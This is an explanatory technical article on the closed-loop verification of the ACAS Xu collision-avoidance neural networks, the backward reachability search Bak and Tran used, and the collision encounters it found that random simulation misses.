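# Quantized state backreachability and the unsafe neural-network compression of ACAS Xu

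## The ACAS Xu networks and how they were tested before 2022

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft and advises a turn when the two are likely to come too close. Its logic was originally a very large table of scores. Researchers compressed an early prototype's table into 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backward from every possible collision, with positions, speeds and heading rounded to a grid. They found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, failed to prevent a collision, even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed.

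By then the 45 networks were a standard test case in neural-network verification, where researchers try to prove what a network can and cannot output. Similar networks had done well in millions of simulated encounters. Neither the proofs nor the simulations ruled out such collisions, because of how the networks were developed and what each kind of test measured.

### From a score table to 45 networks

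ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the successor to TCAS, which large airliners carry today. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and applies a long list of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X replaces the rules with a table computed in advance. The airliner version advises pilots to climb or descend. Many unmanned aircraft climb too slowly to rely on such advice, so ACAS Xu can also advise turns, and the 45 networks deal only with turns.

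ACAS Xu steers one aircraft, the ownship, to avoid another, the intruder. It is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The verification literature usually treats an NMAC as a collision, although Katz and colleagues put the chance of an actual impact in an NMAC at less than one in ten.

To compute the table, the designers first model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The states are the possible geometries of the encounter and the actions are the advisories. The probabilities allow for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who responds late. The rewards are penalties, with a large one for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening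 or reversing an alert.

Dynamic programming then solves the model from the end. It starts where no time remains and the outcome is plain, and steps back one moment at a time. For each state s and advisory a it computes

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

that is, the immediate reward R plus the value of each state s′ that may follow, weighted by its probability P, on the assumption that the best advisory a′ comes next. The scores Q fill the table. In flight the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score. This policy is optimal on average, under the model's probabilities, and it trades the risk of collision against the nuisance of alerts. Nothing in the procedure promises that collisions never happen.

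Seven variables describe a state:

| Input | Meaning | Operating range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
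| τ | seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 upward |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five values |

Turns do not affect vertical motion, so the designers used τ alone to represent the vertical side of the encounter. It stays at 0 when the aircraft fly at the same altitude. The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right (WL and WR, 1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (SL and SR, 3 degrees a second). The system issues a new advisory every second.

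The table was too large for older avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that its grid had 120 million points. With five scores at each point, the table held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 GB, even after the designers had thinned the dynamic programming output by a factor of 180. A modern computer can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the logic had to fit on the older hardware, where anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Methods that exploit repetition and symmetry in the table did not shrink it enough. Decision trees of up to 100 MB did fit, but their best advisory differed from the table's in more than 6% of states.

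A neural network with six hidden layers needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, and gave a different advisory from the optimised table in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million grid points. In many states the best and second-best scores are so close that a tiny numerical error can change the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with an asymmetric penalty, which is larger for errors that lower the best advisory's score or raise another advisory's score. With this penalty the network reproduced 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74% with ordinary squared error.

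The single network was also fifty times slower than the table. To recover the speed, the researchers split the data by previous advisory and by τ and trained a small network on each part. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verification tool of the same name, lists the nine values of τ as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. (Bak and Tran print 50 instead of 40.) With five possible previous advisories, this gives 45 networks. Each takes the remaining five inputs and returns five scores. The resulting advisory and τ determine which network runs a second later. When the aircraft fly at the same altitude, only the five networks for τ = 0 run.

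There is more than one set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, and they are easy to confuse. The small networks in the compression study have six hidden layers of 45 units, or about 11,000 parameters each. The public networks, used by *Reluplex* and nearly all later verification work, have six hidden layers of 50 units, or about 13,000 parameters each. The sign convention also differs, so the selected advisory is the one with the highest score in the compression study but the lowest in the public networks. HCAS and VCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses as its test case, are separate open-source demonstrations inspired by early ACAS X prototypes.

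### Ten million simulated encounters

The compression study judged its networks by simulation. In a first round of 1.5 million encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise, the table led to an NMAC with probability 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ and the single large network with probability 1.272 × 10⁻⁴. The researchers then revised the table and simulated 10 million encounters for the table and for each version of the 45 small networks:

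| Logic | NMAC | Alert | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 |

The first set of networks was about 25% more dangerous than the table. Two changes to the training data closed the gap. One removed an abrupt penalty that the networks could not reproduce well, and the penalty was added back to their output afterwards. The other accounted for adjustments that the real system makes to the scores in flight. The final networks were very slightly safer than the table and alerted less often, though they reversed turn direction somewhat more often. Julian and colleagues attributed the good result to the networks' smoothness, since they interpolate between grid points instead of using the nearest one as the table does.

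This result is good evidence that compression did no harm overall, but weak evidence about particular encounters. If every encounter counts equally, the two rates correspond to 1,472 NMACs for the table and 1,451 for the final networks. The networks could have prevented 21 NMACs and caused none, or prevented 300 and caused 279 others. The study shows two encounters in which the network avoids an NMAC that the table does not, but the totals don't show how many encounters had the opposite result.

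Bak and Tran raise the same worry about the usual safety metric, which compares the number of NMACs with and without the system. A system can do very well on this metric and still occasionally steer an aircraft into a collision that would not have happened if the aircraft had flown straight.

An average also depends on which encounters are simulated. Simulations of this kind typically draw encounters from statistical models fitted to recorded air traffic, so common situations come up often and unusual ones seldom. This is right for estimating risk in real airspace, but an unusual pairing of speeds may hardly appear among millions of samples, and would barely affect the average if it did. If the simulation includes sensor noise, an NMAC alone does not show whether the sensors or the logic was at fault. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensing partly for this reason, since any remaining collision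 must then come from the logic.

Julian and colleagues wrote that simulations "are not enough to guarantee" correct behaviour in every state, and they pointed to formal methods, Reluplex in particular, for such a guarantee. The rates they reported also do not apply directly to the public networks, which have a different size.

### What the proofs covered

Reluplex answers questions of one form: is there an input within given bounds for which the network's output meets a given condition? The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. Once it is settled for every unit which of the two it does, the whole network is linear and ordinary linear programming gives the answer. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a unit's input and output disagree for a while, repairing the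 disagreement as the search goes on, and splitting into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. To prove a property, the user asks for an input that violates it. If the search shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including all those between the points that a simulation would sample. (The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, so a small risk of rounding error remains.)

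The *Reluplex* paper states ten such properties, φ1 to φ10. Several held, including φ6, which requires the network for τ = 0 to return COC throughout a specified range with no previous alert and a distant intruder. φ2 requires that COC never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers judged these failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. φ8 also failed, and its counterexample confirmed what simulations had already shown, that the network disagreed with the table.

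φ3 is the property that Bak and Tran pick out as typical. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not return COC, so it must advise some turn. In numbers, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, while the ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. Reluplex proved φ3 for all 42 networks on which its authors tested it, in just under eight hours of computing.

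If the two aircraft are at the same altitude (τ = 0) and closing at about 1,940 ft/s or faster, they pass each other within 0.93 seconds from 1,800 ft. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees and moves it sideways by a little over 20 ft. Even at the edge of the permitted range, the intruder starts only about 110 ft to one side, and the small difference in heading adds a few tens of feet. The separation therefore drops far below 500 ft whatever the network advises. So for the five networks with τ = 0, φ3 is true in every state it covers, and all of those states end in an NMAC.

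φ5 goes further. It requires a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left at a distance of 250 to 400 ft, again with τ = 0. Those states already lie inside the 500 ft radius.

It is still useful to know that these networks do not return COC with an intruder dead ahead, since a network that did would be plainly defective. But φ3 is an open-loop property, which constrains a single run of a network: for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y. Closed-loop safety concerns a sequence of runs. A network receives the state s₁ and returns the advisory a₁, the aircraft move for a second and arrive at s₂, and a₁ helps to select the network that receives s₂. The system is safe if no such sequence, from any permitted starting state, reaches an NMAC. An encounter can last more than a hundred seconds, with as many advisories, and these can each look sensible alone but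 together lead to a collision. φ3 does not even specify the direction of the turn, and it does not constrain what the network advised ten seconds earlier, when a turn could still have helped.

*Reluplex* acknowledged this gap and suggested combining its method with an earlier analysis of aircraft motion to check that following the networks' advisories "indeed leads to collision avoidance".

The field mostly took up the ten properties instead. They were a convenient test because the networks were public, small enough to handle and hard enough to distinguish one tool from another, and they are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 instances, in which each tool checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 on one network each, with a time limit of 116 seconds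 per instance. Three tools settled all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Bak and a colleague built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. In 2017, Reluplex took more than four and a half days to check φ1 alone on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

The benchmark is close to exhausted as a test of solvers, and it is now only loosely connected to flying. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes φ2 as requiring that COC (clear of conflict) not be the best advisory, whereas the original property requires that it not be the worst. This is probably a slip over the sign convention, but taken literally it would forbid the network from advising COC when the intruder is slow and more than ten miles away.

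The ownship never moves in any of these 186 questions, so answering them faster does not show whether the system prevents collisions. Some researchers had attempted closed-loop proofs before 2022, but for a simpler system or from small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran set out to cover every starting state and every speed in the operating range.

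## How the backward search works and what its theorems guarantee

A proof about a neural network normally has to cover infinitely many inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding every input to a grid before the network runs. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so one can check a property by running the network on each. The method needs no analysis of the network's layers, so it works for any architecture.

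Jia and Rinard could not get the data behind the public ACAS Xu networks, so they trained their own on a modified version of HorizontalCAS (HCAS), the open-source demonstration system. Their grid had 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, or 860,672 points. Running a network on every point took 0.384 seconds for five hidden layers of 50 units and 0.866 seconds for seven layers of 100. Checking any open-loop property takes at most this long. Property φ9 from the *Reluplex* list covers only 60 of the points and took 0.002 seconds to check on either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the layers, took 0.6 seconds for φ9 on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one.

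The rounding changes the controller, since two nearby states in the same grid cell now get the same advisory. Jia and Rinard considered this acceptable because the original table was already used by looking up the nearest grid point. They also proposed keeping the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the controller that flies is the one that was verified. If the check runs the same code that will fly, floating-point error cannot invalidate the result either. The main limit is the number of inputs, because each additional input multiplies the size of the grid. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that the approach may not suit controllers with more inputs than ACAS Xu.

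All of this concerned single runs of a network. To apply rounding to whole encounters, Bak and Tran rounded the physical state instead of the network's inputs and searched backward from the collisions.

The networks take a distance and two angles, but aircraft move in x and y. A grid over x and y has square position cells, while a grid over distance and direction has curved wedges, which are awkward to combine with the flat-sided sets that the method uses. The conversion from x and y to distance and angles is also non-linear, so it is easy for a single point but hard for a whole set of states. With rounding, the method converts only one point per cell. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, an earlier forward analysis of the same closed loop by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, had to convert whole sets. In one of its tail-chase scenarios, uncertainty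 in both x and y made one of the two tools split the sets until it ran out of memory.

The second change keeps the search's starting set small. With cells 500 ft wide, it takes about 46,000 to cover every relative position within the system's range of 60,760 ft, but only four to cover the positions that count as a collision. A backward search also skips encounters that could never end in a collision.

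Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that a neural network cannot simply be run backward, because a ReLU output of zero could have come from any input of zero or less, and the weight matrices may have no inverse. They distinguish the backreachable set, the states from which some command leads to the target, from the backprojection set, the states from which the network's own command does. Bak and Tran compute a backreachable set from the aircraft's motion alone, then run the network forward on its cells to find the part that belongs to the backprojection set.

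### The model of an encounter

The model assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate. The analysis checks for collisions only once a second, when the system issues an advisory. In the model, COC means flying straight, although in service it would leave the aircraft free to manoeuvre.

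Vertical motion has two cases. Either the aircraft stay at the same altitude and τ remains 0, or τ counts down by one each second and a collision can occur only once it reaches 0. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system always gives COC.

A turning aircraft flies along a circle, and in terms of speed v and heading h its motion is not linear, since dx/dt = v cos h and dy/dt = v sin h. It becomes linear if the two velocity components vx and vy replace speed and heading. For a heading that changes at a constant rate c, in radians per second,

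dx/dt = vx,  dy/dt = vy,  dvx/dt = −c·vy,  dvy/dt = c·vx.

Every right-hand side is now a constant times one of the variables. The rate c is constant only while one advisory lasts, so each of the five advisories has its own matrix A_c, acting on eight variables (four for each aircraft). If s is the state now, the state is exactly e^(A_c)·s one second later and exactly e^(−A_c)·s one second earlier, where e^(A_c) is the matrix exponential. Each one-second step rotates the ownship's velocity by 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees.

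The same matrix can carry a whole set of states back at once. Bak and Tran represent such a set as an AH-polytope, a term from Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. It consists of a polytope, described by linear inequalities, and an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) applied to it:

{ x : x = Vα + c₀ for some α with Cα ≤ d }.

Here C and d describe the polytope, and V and c₀ describe the map. Applying a matrix W to the set replaces V with WV and c₀ with Wc₀ and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Intersecting the set with a half-space Gx ≤ g adds the inequality GVα ≤ g − Gc₀. Both operations are exact, and linear programming finds the largest and smallest value of any variable over the set. Inequalities are also far more compact than a list of corners; an eight-dimensional box, for example, has 16 faces but 256 corners.

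### From the collisions to a starting state

Only relative position and heading matter to the networks, so the search can place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of every collision. What remains is to cover all possible states of the ownship and both speeds. The first grid used steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees:

| Quantity | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ownship position, within 500 ft of the intruder | 4 |
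| Ownship speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship heading, 360 degrees | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| τ fixed at 0, or counting down | 2 |

The product is 1,267,200 partitions, and the search treats each separately. The partitions cover slightly more than the true collision states. This excess can cause a false alarm but cannot make the search miss a collision. For example, the corners of the four squares lie outside the 500 ft circle. Each range of speeds and headings also has curved edges, so Bak and Tran enclose it in a pentagon. At the top speed of 1,200 ft/s, the pentagon's outermost corner corresponds to about 1,200.1 ft/s.

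For each partition, the algorithm starts with a set S of states, the advisory a that was in force during the last second, and τ. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It multiplies S by the matrix e^(−A_c) for advisory a. The result, P, contains every state from which one second of flight under a leads into S. If τ is counting down, it adds one second to τ.
2. It picks one of the five advisories, a′, that could have been in force before a. Together, a′ and τ determine which of the 45 networks would have run.
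3. It lists the grid cells that P touches. Linear programming gives the box around P, and a further check removes the cells in the box that P misses.
4. It runs the network once for each cell, with the position rounded to the cell's centre. If the output is a, it keeps the cell. If not, the quantized system would have issued a different advisory there, so these states do not lead into S.
5. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the encounter has a valid start, and the algorithm reports the partition as unsafe.
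6. If it has kept every cell, it goes back to step 1 with the whole of P in place of S, and a′ in place of a. If it has kept only some, it cuts P along the cell boundaries and continues with each kept piece separately. If it has kept none, no predecessor exists under a′.

The algorithm does this for all five choices of a′. A partition is safe if every branch runs out of predecessors before reaching a valid start.

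The rounding affects only step 4. P keeps the aircraft's exact positions, so rounding errors in position do not build up from one second to the next. The splitting in step 6 makes the search computationally demanding. In Bak and Tran's illustration, P touches nine cells, eight of which produce the right advisory, and the algorithm continues with eight pieces. Three pieces would be enough to cut out the other cell and leave convex sets, but they did not implement this reduction.

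In principle a branch could also go on forever. Two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed and heading would get no farther apart as the search moved back in time, and if the network advised COC there, the search would never reach a start. Bak and Tran mention that endless paths are possible but found none.

The last two seconds of a collision that they print in full show what one backward step does. The ownship flies at 114.3 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100.3 ft/s, both at the same altitude. With the intruder at the origin in second 62, the printed distances and angles give these positions, in feet east and north:

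| | Second 62 | Second 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | (0, 0) | (−1,100, 0) |
| Ownship | (216, 133) | (177, 241) |
| Ownship's heading, south of east | 71.46° | 68.46° |
| Separation | 253.5 ft | 1,299.3 ft |

The advisory in force between the two seconds was a strong right turn (SR). Undoing it turns the ownship 3 degrees to the left and moves it back along its arc, while the intruder moves back 1,100 ft to the west. The calculated separation at second 61 matches the printed value.

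The search must next check whether the system would have issued SR in second 61. In the trace, the previous advisory was a weak right turn (WR), and the network for WR did return SR. The search runs backward without the previous advisory, so it tries all five networks and follows each one that returns SR. It would also give the networks a rounded position. On the 500 ft grid, the intruder is 1,250 ft west and 250 ft south of the ownship, so the distance is about 1,275 ft instead of 1,299 ft. The printed trace comes from a replay without rounding, so there the network received the exact distance.

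### Soundness

The first theorem states that if the algorithm reports every partition as safe, then the quantized system is safe. Bak and Tran prove it by contradiction. Suppose the quantized system allowed an encounter s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that ends in a collision. The partitions cover all collision states, so sₙ lies in one of them. The backward step is exact, so P contains sₙ₋₁. That state lies in one of the listed cells. Since the encounter is possible, the network returns the required advisory for this cell when the algorithm tries the right a′, so the algorithm keeps the cell and continues with a set that contains sₙ₋₁. The same argument applies to each earlier state back to s₁, where the algorithm would have reported the partition as unsafe.

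The proof holds even if the networks are inaccurate, large or not smooth. It assumes exact set operations, but a computer rounds numbers when it solves the linear programs. The protection against floating-point error that Jia and Rinard describe therefore covers running the networks but not the set operations.

The theorem applies only to the quantized system, so a safety proof carries over to an aircraft only if the aircraft rounds its state in the same way. Rober and colleagues criticise the method for this, because rounding can change the controller's behaviour. They also object that the method does not handle continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, but this does not matter for ACAS Xu, which has five possible outputs.

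### Refinement and completeness

A collision in the quantized system may likewise not occur in the original one, so Bak and Tran replay each collision they find. When the search reaches a valid start, it has a set of starting states. They choose the centre of the largest ball that fits inside this set as a witness and simulate the encounter from there without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the original system is unsafe.

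If the two aircraft do not collide, the rounding must have changed an advisory along the way. A single changed advisory can be enough to prevent the collision, because it alters the flight path and selects a different network for the next second. The procedure then halves one of the three grid steps, taking them in turn, and searches again. Halving all three once multiplies the number of partitions by 32, to about 40 million, but the search can begin with the regions that were unsafe on the coarser grid.

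The second theorem, which Bak and Tran call completeness, states that this procedure eventually either proves the quantized system safe or finds a collision in the original system. They point out that the quantized system can be safe while the original is not, in which case the procedure stops without finding the original's collisions. An older method gives a stronger guarantee about the original system, though for a simpler class of systems. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) guarantees, at any chosen resolution, either a real counterexample or an approximation of the system's own reachable states with known bounds.

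The completeness proof assumes that the original system is "robustly unsafe", meaning that there is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each advisory transforms the aircraft's state by an invertible matrix, so the whole sequence does too, and it maps the ball to an ellipsoid with nonzero volume inside the set of collision states. Once the grid is fine enough, at least one partition fits inside this ellipsoid. Bak and Tran conclude that any witness obtained from that partition must lie in the original ball, and so must collide when replayed.

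The assumption is reasonable because it excludes only collisions that disappear if the starting state shifts by the slightest amount, and these hardly matter for flying. Similar assumptions are common in the verification of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, because no algorithm can settle every safety question about them. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) credits the computer scientist Martin Fränzle with apparently the first method of this kind, which is guaranteed to finish only on robust problems. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) showed that every true and robust statement that a hybrid system can reach some state has a proof.

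The final step of the argument is less secure because the proof does not show that the original and quantized systems give the same advisories. The ellipsoid comes from the original system's advisories, but the search follows the quantized system's. Suppose that at some point in a real collision the original network ranks WR slightly above SR, and rounding reverses the order. The search then discards this cell when it looks for WR. It may find no path from that partition, or a path with different advisories whose witness lies outside the ball and in which the aircraft pass each other safely.

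The gap would close if the theorem also required the chosen advisory to beat the others by some margin at every step. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with its inputs, so an advisory that wins clearly at one point also wins at nearby points, and rounding doesn't change it when the cells are small enough. The path must also avoid places where an input itself jumps, such as θ passing from π to −π. Since several histories can lead to the same collision state, the condition has to hold for every history that the search might find from that partition. Exact ties between advisories should be rare, so the theorem is probably correct in substance, but the printed proof is incomplete and doesn't show how fine the grid must be.

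For systems that are not robustly unsafe, Bak and Tran offer a fallback, which they concede is less practical. The networks store numbers with a finite precision of 32 bits, so repeatedly halving the grid spacing must eventually make the grid as fine as the numbers themselves, and the quantized and original systems then coincide. At a distance of 60,000 ft, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.004 ft apart, and reaching that spacing from 500 ft takes 17 halvings. Each halving quadruples the number of position cells, so the 1.27 million partitions would become about 2 × 10¹⁶, even with speeds and headings left on the coarse grid. The fallback also fits poorly with the backward step, which treats positions as exact real numbers.

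Searching the suspicious regions first can reveal a collision much sooner, but it does not help when none exists. For the full operating range, Bak and Tran needed no refinement, because witnesses from the first, coarsest grid already led to collisions in the original system.

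## The collisions found, and why random simulation misses many of them

On that grid, the backward search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe*, the preprint of their study, that changing the order of the partitions changed which collision the search found first, but that the search was usually just as quick.

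The paper lists four collisions of the original system second by second. Two of them, a tail chase and a crossing with a slow ownship, came from the search over the full operating range. The other two came from narrower searches, one limited to ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s and the other to slow intruders.

The traces do not show where the aircraft would have gone without any advisories, but the starting states are enough to work it out. The straight-flight distances below, and the other "what if" distances in this section, are this reference's own calculation. Place the ownship at the origin, flying along the x-axis, with positive angles to its left. The intruder's relative position r and relative velocity v are then

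r = (ρ cos θ, ρ sin θ),  v = (v_int cos ψ − v_own, v_int sin ψ).

If neither aircraft turns, they pass at a distance of |r × v| / |v|, where r × v stands for r_x·v_y − r_y·v_x. In the tail chase, r is (−59,367, 15,910) ft and v is (937.7, −322.4) ft/s, which gives 4,257 ft. If τ is counting down, the relevant distance is |r + τv|, the separation when τ reaches 0.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance at first turn advisory | Separation in straight flight | Separation with the system |
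|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 54,540 ft | 4,257 ft | 253.5 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 53,264 ft | 56,100 ft | 498.5 ft |
| Slow ownship | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 59,661 ft | 493 ft | 309.3 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 35,437 ft | 75 ft | 470.9 ft |

The limit is 500 ft, so the advisories caused the collisions in the tail chase and the fast-ownship encounter and failed to prevent the other two.

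### Collisions that the advisories created

In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at the same altitude and almost ten times the ownship's speed. The ownship starts about 2,200 ft to one side of the intruder's path and is moving away from that path at 33 ft/s. For seven seconds the system returns COC, and continuing to do so would have kept the aircraft apart. In second 8 it advises a weak right turn, towards the intruder's path. The ownship then turns right by 88.5 degrees over 54 seconds and is crossing in front of the intruder when the intruder arrives.

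Bak and Tran call this case particularly concerning, and it is their example of what a comparison of total NMACs can hide.

Straight flight would have been even safer in the fast-ownship collision, though the paper does not describe that case in the same way. The aircraft start 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. Flying straight, they would have passed about 4,700 ft apart horizontally after 39 seconds. When they reached the same altitude 36 seconds later, they would have been more than ten miles apart.

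Instead, the system advises a weak right turn in second 6 and holds it for 63 seconds. This turns the ownship until it is flying parallel to the intruder, which is behind it on the right and closing at only about 230 ft per second. The system keeps advising right turns, with strong ones for the last seven seconds, and the ownship crosses the intruder's path. When τ reaches 0, the separation is 498.5 ft, which is 1.5 ft inside the limit. A slightly different definition of a collision would exclude this case, but the advisories would still have brought two aircraft that were not in conflict to within a few hundred feet of each other.

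Bak and Tran judge from their plot of the encounter that the collision was avoidable if the system had stopped advising a right turn for the final few seconds. The calculation supports this if the turn stops early enough. Flying straight from second 69, when the strong turn begins, would have left about 830 ft between the aircraft at τ = 0, but waiting until second 71 would have left only about 340 ft.

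### Collisions that the advisories did not prevent

The slow ownship is on course for a very narrow NMAC, with the intruder crossing from the left and passing 493 ft away. The system advises a weak right turn in second 3, as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 ft. Bak and Tran suggest that turning at that distance is not enough because the ownship is too slow, and that starting advisories at a longer range, probably with retrained networks, might solve the problem. Alternatively, they suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, because COC would leave a real aircraft free to turn.

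The geometry supports the second suggestion. If both aircraft fly straight, the intruder passes just behind the ownship, so a moderate right turn increases the separation. The range was long enough for a weak turn to work. Eighteen seconds of weak right turn followed by COC, which in the model ends the turn, would have left about 1,200 ft between them. Instead, the networks keep turning the ownship right until it has turned 102 degrees and is flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, which then hits it from behind.

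The slow-intruder encounter lasts much longer. Although the aircraft are on course to pass 75 ft apart, the system returns COC for the first 55 seconds. It then advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds, until the intruder is almost directly behind. In second 142, when the aircraft are 4,852 ft apart, the advisory changes to a strong right turn, and they collide 16 seconds later.

At that moment θ changes from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. The direction barely changes, but the value the network receives jumps from one end of its range to the other. The network is not constrained to give matching outputs at the two ends. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

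The change of advisory certainly decided the outcome. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the aircraft would have stayed about 700 ft apart. The same calculation with the strong right turn reproduces the printed final separation to within a foot. It is less certain that the jump in θ caused the change. In the other three traces, θ also passes from 180 to −180 degrees, once with the aircraft about 4,000 ft apart, and the advisory stays the same. Changing direction can also be reasonable when an intruder moves from one side of the tail to the other. Varying θ and ψ around this state could test whether the jump was the cause. A sound policy would change direction at an angle that depends on the intruder's heading, whereas a fault in the input would cause the change at exactly 180 degrees whatever the heading.

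*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* offers indirect support from the open-source demonstration systems. For the paper, researchers at the German Aerospace Center trained networks to reproduce each system's table and stored every wrong answer separately. The share of the table they had to store was 10 to 100 times larger for the horizontal system (HCAS), which has two angles among its inputs, than for the vertical system (VCAS), which has none. They think the jump at 180 degrees is a likely reason and propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump, but they left this change for future work. Each vertical network also had about 75 times as many training points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the angles.

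### What random simulation found

For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. They drew the starting distance uniformly from 60,760 to 63,160 ft, and both angles and both speeds uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with τ counting down from starting values between 25 and 160 seconds. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, as many as the first round of the compression study.

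At the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. Random simulation could therefore show that the system is unsafe, and it also gives some idea of how well the networks usually perform. In straight flight, aircraft that start about 62,000 ft apart come within 500 ft only if their relative velocity points within about 0.46 degrees of the line between them. That would happen in roughly 3,850 of 1.5 million random encounters. Even allowing for the fastest passes, some of which would be missed by checking the distance only once a second, the networks reduce collisions by about 99% or more.

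With τ counting down, the average was only 0.07 collisions per batch, or about seven in all 150 million encounters. A single batch would have had a 93% chance of finding none. In these encounters, a collision counts only during the second when τ reaches 0, and a fast pass lasts about a second. For most random starting values of τ, the simulation therefore misses the collision even when the aircraft meet horizontally.

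The random collisions were also much alike. Bak and Tran write that they mostly involved a slow intruder and a fast ownship, but their own figures show the opposite. At the same altitude, the intruder's mean speed was 997.8 ft/s and the ownship's was 133.4 ft/s. (They also give a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s for the intruder's speed. With that mean, a minimum of 927.6 and a maximum of 1,200 ft/s, it could not exceed about 119, so at least one of the figures is wrong.) The backward search found collisions at speeds far outside those in the random sample:

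| | Most extreme in 150 million random encounters | Found by the backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, τ counting down | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

If an event never occurs in 150 million independent samples, its probability is very likely below one in 50 million. Collisions like the slow-intruder one are therefore extremely rare under uniform sampling, but a single one rules out a proof of safety. The backward search finds them more easily because it doesn't rely on chance to hit the right starting state.

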